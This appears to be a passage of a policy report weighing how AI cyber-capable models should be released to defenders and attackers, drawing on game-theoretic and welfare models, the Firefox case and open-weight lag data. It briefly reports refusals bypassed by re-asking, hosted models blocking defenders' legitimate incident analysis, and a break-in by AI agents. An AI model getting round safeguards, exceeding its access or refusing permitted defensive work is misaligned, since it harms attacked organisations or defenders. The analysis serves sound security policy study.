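Faghani represents attackers mainly by how fast they turn a known flaw into an exploit. An older model has them searching for flaws too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding zero-days. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender independently finds *D*, the attacker can expect to hold

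*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed.

If software has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker holds 9 that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 50, the attacker holds 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Later, extra effort helps the defender, who has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender, but they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

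The model suggests that releasing a powerful tool can be dangerous for a while even if the tool eventually makes everyone safer. But it counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which assumes that repair is instant and unlimited. Suppose instead that the defender can fix only 30 of the 100 flaws, however many it finds. When each side has found 90, the attacker has 63 usable flaws instead of 9, and when each has found all 100, it has 70. Those 70 would no longer be zero-days, because the defender would know about them, but the attacker could still use them to get in. The number of usable flaws keeps rising as both sides find more, so the later phase that favours defence never arrives.

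*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies invest in defence. Where only attackers invest, attackers gain. A hospital that can't afford to use the new model would stay in the phase that favours attackers while better-funded organisations left it.

### Whether a hidden flaw is any safer

Opponents of pacing reply that a flaw is in the software whether or not anyone has reported it. The objection is serious, because in the invented team's case pacing changes only how many of the unrepaired flaws people know about. Suppose the team's developer-partners widen access gradually, so that 40 findings arrive each week and no backlog forms. After 100 weeks, the stock of hidden flaws has shrunk so far that even the doubled search turns up only 40 a week, and the developer can release the model in full. By then the team has made 4,000 repairs,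 and 2,000 flaws remain. Both totals would be the same if everyone had received the model on the first day, except that about 300 of the remaining flaws would be known and waiting for repair.

Whether that helps depends on how dangerous a hidden flaw is. Faghani's equations treat a flaw as carrying no risk until defenders learn of it, so they do not address the objection. An older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, cited by Garfinkel and Dafoe, gives some support for treating hidden flaws as fairly safe. He argued that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. If so, finding and patching flaws prevents few attacks, and publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

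AI makes that argument weaker. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is shortening its deadlines because AI has made others more likely to find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck likewise expects other researchers to find many of the flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported, and warns that attackers may exploit some of them first. The owners of affected machines also need to know about flaws to shield the machines or switch off features before a patch exists, and to choose the worst of 300 flaws to fix first.

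The best reply for supporters of pacing is that releasing the model makes hidden flaws more dangerous. While only a few vetted partners have the model, few people can find those flaws. After a general release, attackers who get past the safeguards can use the model to look for them. As long as attackers have no comparable model, holding this one back therefore makes hidden flaws harder for them to find, as well as preventing a backlog of repairs. If attackers already have one, pacing mostly keeps defenders from learning what attackers can find for themselves.

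Even a successful delay achieves little if repair stays slow. The hypothetical team fixes 40 flaws a week while programmers add 30, so over a year's delay the total of 3,000 flaws falls by only 520. If the team used that year to double its capacity, and had enough findings to keep it busy, the total would fall by 2,600 a year thereafter.

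## The case for giving defenders the model first

A developer can give selected defenders a model before releasing it to the public. During this defender-first window, defenders can use the model to look for flaws while attackers have only older tools. Supporters of this approach think the order in which the two sides get a model matters more than whether the model crosses a danger threshold. A threshold helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but defenders and attackers may still get it on the same day if the developer releases it.

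### The head start that secrecy used to give

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied a similar problem for single flaws in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor decides when to publish the patch. The best deadline gives the vendor time to write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw, but is short enough to make the vendor start, since it would have little reason to hurry if the coordinator never published. The customary 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, is a deadline of this kind.

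AI weakens the three conditions under which, according to Landolt and colleagues, the custom protects people. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must patch it before anyone else finds it, and users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

Landolt and colleagues start from a model by Canann. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) adds a hacker who weighs costs and users who may decide that an update isn't worth installing. In that model, disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when hackers could easily find new ones anyway. AI is making new flaws easy to find, so disclosure may make more sense than before, but it gives defenders less time. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders now need to get the tools themselves before attackers do.

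### A game in which the laboratory moves first

The game's three players are a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. It is a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it. The laboratory moves first and chooses a window *W*, the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is a public release. The laboratory can instead choose an embargo, in which both sides keep using the previous model. The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws for up to 48 weeks, and each can attempt one step on one flaw per week.

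Five capability rates describe what an AI model can do. Each is the chance that a week's attempt at a step succeeds. These are the values for three of the five models in the study:

| Capability rate | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering a flaw (both sides) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Writing an exploit (attacker) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Working back from a patch to an exploit (attacker) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
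| Writing a patch (defender) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Testing a patch (defender) | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

These rates are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues got them from a panel of five copies of GPT-5.1, which played a defence specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy read the results of hacking and programming tests and estimated the weekly chances. The panel's disagreements give some idea of the uncertainty but probably understate it, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

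The adoption rate, *ρ*, is the share of all users who install a patch in each week after it ships. It is 0.11 in the main results, so everyone has the patch after nine weeks, and AI models don't speed up installation. Once the attacker has a working exploit, each week of attack does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of users still unpatched.

The laboratory picks the window that gives the highest value of

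*u* − *cW*,

where *u* is the defender's welfare, a negative number that gets closer to zero as damage falls, and *c* is the cost of keeping the model from the public for one more week.

The game makes the defender stronger than a real one, because the defender can see the attacker's progress on every flaw. It also makes the attacker more dangerous, because attacks are free and the attacker wants only to do damage.

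### Why equal access helps so little

When the attacker and defender both upgraded from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare barely improved, from −13.79 to −13.22, and the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where everyone runs hard to stay in the same place. They attribute the result to the defender having more steps to complete than the attacker. An exploit that is ready sooner can also do damage for longer, because users still install patches at the same speed.

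The rates in the table suggest that the number of steps is only part of the explanation. A step with a weekly success rate of 0.25 takes four weeks on average, and each side's average total is the sum of its steps' average times. If both sides use GPT-4o, the attacker takes 39 weeks to get a working exploit and the defender takes 35 to ship a patch. With Opus 4.6, the attacker takes 12 weeks and the defender 13, and with Mythos Preview they take 7 and 10. The defender always has more steps but falls behind only with the later models. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the rate for writing exploits rose more than sixfold, while the rates for writing and testing patches only about tripled.

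So the case against equal access depends heavily on the panel's belief that AI has improved more at attack than at repair. If a new model doubled the speed of every step in attack and repair, it would roughly halve both sides' times and the attacker's lead. A model that was mainly better at testing patches could help the defender even if everyone got it on the same day.

Giving defenders the model first lets them ship a patch before the attacker's exploit is ready, rather than after. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch ships after 10 weeks on average, about a week and a half ahead of the exploit. Keeping the attacker one model behind raised the defender's welfare from −13.22 to −9.47 and cut the frequency of attacks to 0.26. An embargo can't give defenders this lead, because it leaves both sides with the same older model.

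### The best window and what determines it

The best window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix. Compared with public release, that window improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 and reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. More flaws take longer because each side can work on only one at a time. The game is limited to three flaws, and it would be unwise to extend the pattern to the thousands that Mythos Preview found.

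The best length for the window depends as much on the harm done by delaying release as on the flaws. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that harm, so they tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 a week, at which the best window was neither zero nor the full 48 weeks. They thus assume that withholding a frontier model for a week does a twentieth as much harm as a week of attacks on a single unpatched flaw. A higher value shortens the best window, but for the Mythos Preview release, some window was better than none at every value they tried.

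They also tested how much the panel's uncertainty matters by drawing 150 random sets of rates for each of four successive model releases. A window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. This is decent evidence that the result does not depend on the panel's exact numbers, but weaker evidence that a window would be best in practice, since every draw used the same structure and was centred on the panel's estimates.

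In a separate test, the researchers varied the five capability rates to see which ones most affected the outcome. Writing and testing patches had the largest effect on both successful attacks and the defender's welfare. Among the attacker's skills, writing exploits mattered most. Working back from a patch to the flaw it fixes mattered least of the five, because attackers could usually write an exploit for a flaw they had found themselves about as quickly. A developer that gives defenders early access should therefore help them write and test patches as well as find flaws.

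The game has only one laboratory, though, so it doesn't account for a rival cutting the window short. A 24-week window that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April would have ended on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public nearly three weeks before that, although it limited the strongest cyber functions to trusted testers. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models usually trail the best models by about eight months, which is longer than the window.

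### What slow installation does to the result

The adoption rate comes from a 2025 report by the security company Edgescan, in which software companies took 63 days on average to fix a flaw. Landolt and colleagues treat this nine-week average as the time until every user is safe. But if users install a patch at a steady pace over nine weeks, the average user waits only four and a half. For the average to be nine weeks, the last user would have to finish in week eighteen, so the main results assume that people install patches about twice as fast as the data suggest.

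A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It uses the panel's rates for a single flaw, assumes every step takes its average time, and ignores the possibility that attackers find the flaw by studying the patch. Damage is measured in weeks of attack on a completely unpatched population.

| Time until every user has the patch | Damage if both sides have Mythos Preview | Damage if the attacker has only Opus 4.6 | Reduction |
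|---|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 7.6 | 3.1 | 59% |
| 18 weeks | 12.1 | 7.5 | 38% |
| 52 weeks | 29.1 | 24.5 | 16% |

The head start prevents about four and a half weeks' worth of damage in each row. That is probably too generous, since the average gain in the full game is only 2.17 for one flaw. The pattern is more informative than the amounts. Giving defenders the model first is still worthwhile when installation is slow, but it prevents only a small share of the total damage, and most of the rest falls on people who install late.

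A longer window wouldn't fix this. An attacker with Opus 4.6 has a working exploit after about 12 weeks anyway, which is probably why the best window for one flaw is also 12 weeks. In the game, an older model eventually finds any flaw. If an older model could never find some flaws, a long window would protect slow users from those flaws, and the game understates the value of a long window.

### Choosing the defenders

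The game has a single defender, but a real developer has to decide which organisations get the model first. In a May 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon introduced the term "differential access" for arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The report came out almost a year before Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

The 2025 report describes three approaches. For a model with modest cyber skills, the developer promotes access, for instance by publishing the weights or paying for defenders to try it. For a riskier model, the developer manages access with identity checks, monitoring and different functions for different users. For the most dangerous models, the developer denies access by default and makes exceptions for a few defenders.

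How early a defender gets the model depends on its maturity and criticality. Maturity means how secure the organisation is and how well it could use the model, and criticality means how much others depend on the organisation. Companies that score high on both, such as Apple and Microsoft, are "keystone defenders". A power company may be just as critical but lack the staff to use the model. Independent security researchers are skilled but less critical, and they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

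Several example schemes put these ideas into practice. One gives early access and government support to many companies that build security products for energy firms and other infrastructure. Another lets vetted researchers ask a model to write exploits, while filters block the same request from everyone else. A third, for models too dangerous to share, has the owner use the model on defenders' behalf, by staging realistic attacks on their systems or telling them about flaws it has found.

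The remaining scheme is a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders, a small, trusted group that would use AI to find flaws in its own products before release, write and test patches faster, and detect intrusions. Project Glasswing later followed much the same design. Ee and Kraprayoon note that their examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all became Glasswing partners. The 2025 report also suggests that developers could agree on a standard period of early access for major software companies, perhaps 90 days. That figure comes from the disclosure custom, not from a calculation, so it is no better founded than the 168 days from the game.

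The report lists some weaknesses of giving defenders early access. Keystone defenders have strong commercial reasons to adopt AI anyway, so early access goes first to the organisations that need the least help, although they may still adopt it later than attackers do. Attackers might break into a chosen defender to get at the model. Security researchers have long valued openness and may resent a system that favours large companies. Competition law could also hinder cooperation between rivals.

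### Firefox as the favourable case

Mozilla's work on its Firefox web browser is the best-documented example of a defender using a head start well. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that the new Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the model had found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

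Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that 180 of the 271 flaws were high-severity, meaning that ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Across all its April releases, the team fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423.

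Mozilla also needed new software and many people to do this. After receiving a first batch of flaws from Anthropic in February, the team built a system that told a model to look for a bug in a particular file and prove it with a working test. This removed most of the false alarms that had made earlier attempts impractical. The system also had to discard duplicates, sort the findings and pass them to the right engineers. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla says the work involved long days over several months.

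Firefox therefore shows that a strong team can raise its rate of repair more than tenfold for at least a month. But a team needs a lot in place beforehand, including automated testing, engineers who know the code and managers willing to put other work aside. The Firefox team had its system running with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, before it got Mythos Preview, so some of the gain came from preparation rather than exclusive access.

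Installation also favoured defenders, because Firefox updates itself. Calvano (2017), in *Measuring the Performance of Firefox Quantum with RUM*, found that most new versions peaked within about a week, at 75% to 80% of Firefox traffic. About 10% of traffic came from extended-support versions, which updated much more slowly. These figures are old, but they suggest an adoption rate several times the 0.11 used in the game, where attackers stop reverse-engineering patches once about 45% of users install them each week.

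It's harder to say how many attacks the head start prevented. The team doesn't usually build exploits to test whether a bug is usable, and treats certain kinds of memory error as dangerous without further proof. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few privileges, so an attacker would usually need to combine several bugs. Mozilla also says that an elite human researcher could have found each bug. Some attackers may therefore have already known about a few of them, and without the early search, others could have found them with their own models.

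### Small defenders and their suppliers

Even if all of this is true, the model goes to Mozilla and Apple while a county hospital gets nothing, an objection Ee and Kraprayoon raise themselves. They call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations", which hold sensitive data or run vital systems but have old equipment and too few security staff. Many have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI removes that protection by making attacks easier, so an early-access programme that ignores these organisations could leave them worse off relative to everyone else.

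Supporters of early access usually reply that small defenders benefit through their suppliers. A hospital with three IT staff would gain little from direct access to Mythos Preview, but it would gain a good deal if the makers of its browser and operating system fixed flaws in those products before attackers found them. Cloud companies and managed security providers, which run other organisations' defences for a fee, each serve many customers. Giving them better tools could help thousands of small organisations at once, so Ee and Kraprayoon recommend starting with them.

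This reply is convincing when the supplier can carry out the whole repair. A cloud company that patches its own servers protects every customer on them. The reply is much less convincing for the X-ray viewer, because a head start for the device company may only move the backlog of repairs from the company to the hospital.

Suppliers' patches also don't fix mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems. The 2025 report examines five well-known attacks on infrastructure, three of which involved no major software flaw. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, the weak point was a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. A managed security provider might notice such a gap, if the organisation can afford to hire one.

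Ee and Kraprayoon don't expect the market to solve this, because small and varied customers are unattractive to security companies. They want governments to pay for tools built for particular sectors and to place engineers inside organisations that can't hire their own. If governments do neither, giving defenders early access will mostly protect people whose software updates automatically.

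## The case that restriction holds back defenders more than attackers

The organisations that an early-access programme leaves out are also the ones least able to get round a restriction. A state agency or a rich criminal group that wants a withheld AI model can try to steal its weights, or distil it by training another model on its answers. It can also buy access from someone with an approved account, or wait for another laboratory to publish something comparable. A county hospital, or the volunteer who maintains the X-ray viewer's image library, can realistically only wait. A restriction may therefore delay these defenders for longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

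Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Commey recounts that its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading models through commercial services, which blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, so the evidence never left the company. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

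One incident can't show how often refusals hold defenders back, and a company with less skilled staff might not have had another model ready. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted model on the defender's own machines as a fallback.

Restricting access also protects developers' subscription revenue and their data on how customers use the model. Commey points out that a company may therefore restrict a model for longer than is good for the public. Conversely, a company may give its weights away to win market share, leaving other people to suffer any harm from misuse.

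### Four policies and three groups

Commey's welfare model compares four things a laboratory could do with a finished AI model:

- keep it on a service the laboratory controls, for approved users
- give it to selected defenders first, then publish the weights
- publish the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove
- publish the weights at once with minimal restrictions

Sophisticated attackers can pursue a substitute if a laboratory withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get, so there are more of them when access is easy. Defenders are a large, scattered population of maintainers and organisations, and their number helps because between them they know code, languages and equipment that one central team would miss.

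While the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each get an adequate substitute after a random wait. Commey's baseline rates are a constant 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, so the average waits are nearly 13 months and about 17 months. At these rates, the attackers get a substitute first 58% of the time. Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

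### Access inversion

To compare the two delays, Commey adds up each group's time with the capability, giving later time less weight. If the discount rate is *g* and a group gets a substitute at time *T*, its discounted access from then on is *e*<sup>−*gT*</sup>/*g*. For a group that acquires substitutes at a constant rate *r*, the average value of *e*<sup>−*gT*</sup> is *r*/(*r* + *g*). Expected access under restriction is therefore

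*r* / (*g*(*r* + *g*)).

This amount rises with *r*, so under restriction sophisticated attackers get a larger amount of discounted access than defenders if and only if the attackers get substitutes faster. Commey calls this access inversion.

The baseline discount rate is 0.35, which makes a day of access a year from now worth about 70% of a day today. Immediate release would give everyone 1/0.35, or 2.86, discounted years of access. Under restriction, the attackers get 2.09 and the defenders 1.90. The attackers therefore lose 0.77 discounted years and the defenders lose 0.95, a difference of 0.18 years, or about 67 days.

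The result follows almost directly from the assumption that attackers are faster, and it doesn't show that release is better. In this example, restriction still makes attackers lose nine months of access, while defenders lose eleven. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends on what each group would do with that time.

### What release adds by a given date

A laboratory might instead ask who would be better equipped a year from now if it released the model today. The chance that a group still has no substitute at time *t* is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Release makes a difference only in that case, so it adds

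*q* × *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>

to the group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the AI model is to that group. If it is equally useful to both, release always adds more for the slower group. But the baseline sets direct usefulness at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders, and that changes the result at short horizons.

| Time after release | Added for attackers, equal usefulness | Added for defenders, equal usefulness | Added for attackers, baseline usefulness | Added for defenders, baseline usefulness |
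|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

With baseline usefulness, release adds more for attackers during roughly the first seven months and more for defenders after that. (The table leaves out the extra protection from having many defenders take part.) The order can also reverse. In Commey's example, attackers acquire substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and after a year release has added 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders.

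### Where broad release overtakes control

The faster attackers can get a substitute for the model, the less harm control prevents. Their speed makes no difference under immediate release, because they already have the model. So control becomes worse relative to release as attackers get faster, and release may be the better policy if they are fast enough.

Commey derives this threshold for a simple version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Suppose first that attackers could never get a substitute, and work out how much worse release would then be than control, per year. Divide that by the yearly harm attackers do once they have the model, and call the result *θ*. Release overtakes control when the attackers' rate exceeds

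*gθ* / (1 − *θ*).

If *θ* is 1 or more, control is better no matter how fast attackers are. If *θ* is zero or less, release is at least as good as control, even when attackers have no other route.

The baseline values give a *θ* of 0.53 for open weights with safeguards, provided that a unit of capability does as much harm when attackers use it as it prevents when defenders use it. The threshold is then 0.39 a year, an average wait of about two and a half years. The assumed attackers are much faster than that, so release is the better option. If a unit of attack capability does twice as much harm as a unit of defence prevents, the threshold rises to 1.13 a year and control is narrowly better. The ranking thus depends on the ratio of harm done to harm prevented, which is very hard to estimate.

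### Why each policy wins somewhere

Commey's main comparison uses a more complicated version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. In the baseline case, the defender-first window ranks slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards, followed by control and then minimally restricted weights. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey considered only windows of up to two years and warns against reading the length as a recommendation.

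The ranking changes mostly with the amount of opportunistic misuse. If there is very little, safeguards hinder defenders without deterring much, so minimally restricted weights are best. At moderate levels, safeguards deter enough misuse to justify hindering defenders. At higher levels, it becomes worth delaying publication while selected defenders use the model. Permanent control is best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

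Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs to see how far this depends on the baseline. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, control in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, control was best in 32.3% of cases, close to the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards.

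The share of cases in which control was best fell from 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest sophisticated attackers to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. It rose from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Within these ranges, less skilled attackers had more effect on whether control was best than sophisticated ones did, although the argument for broad access starts from sophisticated attackers.

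Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one they may legally use, and at what cost
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested, working protection
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
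- how much extra defensive work comes from wider participation, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attack or protection
- how often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay inside the defender's own systems

The third is close to absorption capacity. There is most evidence on the first, though it measures when substitutes appear rather than when a particular attacker has one working.

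### How far open-weight models lag on cyber skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cautions that neither result predicts how soon open-weight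 models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were released in late July, narrowed part of that gap. AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The difference was larger when the models had to write exploits for 41 flaws in the engine that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

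The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. If so, training on a restricted model's answers may be a poor way to get its most dangerous skills, and attackers who want those skills would have to steal the weights or wait. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap mostly to reliability over long operations, and less to basic security knowledge.

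The research group Epoch AI has published a newer estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index that combines several security tests. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. So more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had matched it on this index, and the best closed models had reached 171. Some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag has grown since July.

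The lag in general ability can be much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. Moonshot had removed attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, so the model's lag in cyber skills is probably longer than 64 days. Epoch's October figure predates the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

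Governments have other ways to get capable models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China either has models comparable to the leading US ones or will have them in slightly less than a year. If a state already has a substitute, withholding a model from everyone else does not reduce that state's capability. In that case, Commey concludes, the restriction is worth keeping only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits people give up.

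The open-weight lag supports the case for broad access less than it may appear to. When Z.ai publishes a model, defenders can download it the same day attackers can. Attackers are ahead only through routes defenders don't have, such as theft, and only until an adequate open-weight model comes out. Commey assumes the two groups' waits are independent, which rules out a single event that ends both. If an adequate open-weight model reached everyone after six and a half months, the attackers' 67-day advantage in the baseline example would shrink to about ten days.

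However, defenders who can download a model's weights may not be able to use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital would have. Some defenders could use a smaller version or pay a company to host the model, but they would get it working later than a state agency with its own data centre.

### Opportunistic attackers gain the most

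Many attackers have no practical way to steal or copy a restricted model, so their acquisition rate is close to zero. Releasing the model therefore gives them nearly all of its usefulness at any time horizon. If the model is equally useful to every group, release adds about 1.0 to these attackers' capability after a year on the earlier table's scale, compared with 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders. This gain is the most serious objection to publishing weights, because an attacker may not need to be sophisticated to attack a badly protected hospital.

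Such attackers may not need much money either. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixed versions reached users. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, and a real attacker would have other expenses, but at $1.19 per attempt an attacker can afford many failures.

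Supporters of open weights reply that safeguards can deter casual users even if experts can remove them. Commey assumes in the baseline that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The tests give little reason to think current safeguards prevent that much misuse. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times, which takes no skill.

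If safeguards deterred nobody and nothing else changed, the threshold in the simple version of Commey's model would rise from 0.39 to 2.45 a year. Broad release would then be better only if sophisticated attackers got substitutes within about five months on average. Removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did, might deter more people than refusals do, because a casual user can't restore a missing skill by repeating the question.

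### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that restricts a model for too long can widen access later, but it can't take back weights it published too early. If researchers then find that a published model is better at attacks than anyone thought, the developer can only warn people.

Commey represents this as a one-time loss from publishing. But the laboratory in the model commits to a policy at the start and never revises it, so the model leaves out the value of being able to learn something and then change course, which favours immediate release. However, keeping control can also cause permanent losses, for instance if someone breaks into the service or the provider suddenly withdraws it from defenders who rely on it. Being able to recall an AI model is also worth less once another laboratory has published a comparable one.

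### Access does not install a patch

The case for broad access fits the volunteer maintainer better than the hospital. A strong AI model could speed up the maintainer's work, but the hospital would still have to wait for the device company's update and then install it. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a hospital or utility also needs people who can supervise a new AI tool and fit it into daily operations without disrupting them, and that it can't acquire that ability quickly. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, making a similar objection to Delangue's argument. A ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

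Commey's own results support the objection. The baseline assumes that both sides can use published weights immediately. When Commey added delays of up to nine months, immediate release with safeguards did better than the defender-first window only if defenders started using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers. Hospitals are unlikely to do so, but some maintainers and companies that run security for many small organisations might.

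Defenders could also get broader access without anyone publishing the weights. For emergencies like the one at Hugging Face, Commey suggests that responders keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that providers offer an emergency mode. Identified responders would get permission for one case, work in an isolated environment and leave a log for later review. Either arrangement could have let Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack without giving opportunistic attackers the same model.

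## How long organisations take to patch

The usual starting point for measuring patching speed is an annual report by the US telecoms company Verizon. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have already used, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully fix such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11.

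The data end in October 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they predate that model's discoveries. They probably overstate how quickly organisations patch flaws in general, since organisations have more reason to hurry when attackers are already using a flaw.

The 43 days can't be the median for all KEV flaws, because organisations finished fixing only about a quarter of them, and a median for the whole set can't be known until at least half are fixed. It presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. CyberScoop quotes Verizon's description of it as the time for a flaw to be "fully patched by detection", which suggests that Verizon counts from when a scanner finds the flaw rather than from when the vendor publishes the patch. Atkinson, in *Security Stagflation*, mistakenly calls the 43 days a mean. The difference matters because a few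 flaws left open for years would raise a mean a great deal but barely change a median.

### Counting the flaws that nobody has fixed

An average repair time that counts only finished repairs leaves out the flaws that organisations never fix, which give attackers the most time. The security company Tenable, for example, excluded flaws that had never been repaired from a study of how long flaws last, because they "can skew the overall results".

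Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, keeps them in. A survival curve shows the share of flaws still open after each length of time. Suppose ten hospital workstations need a patch and four get it in the first week, which leaves 60% open. One of the other six joined the study late, so nobody has a record of its second week yet. Staff patch two of the remaining five in that week. The standard method uses only those five, so three-fifths of the 60% stay open, or 36%. In general, the share still open after *t* weeks is

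*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *d*<sub>t</sub>/*n*<sub>t</sub>),
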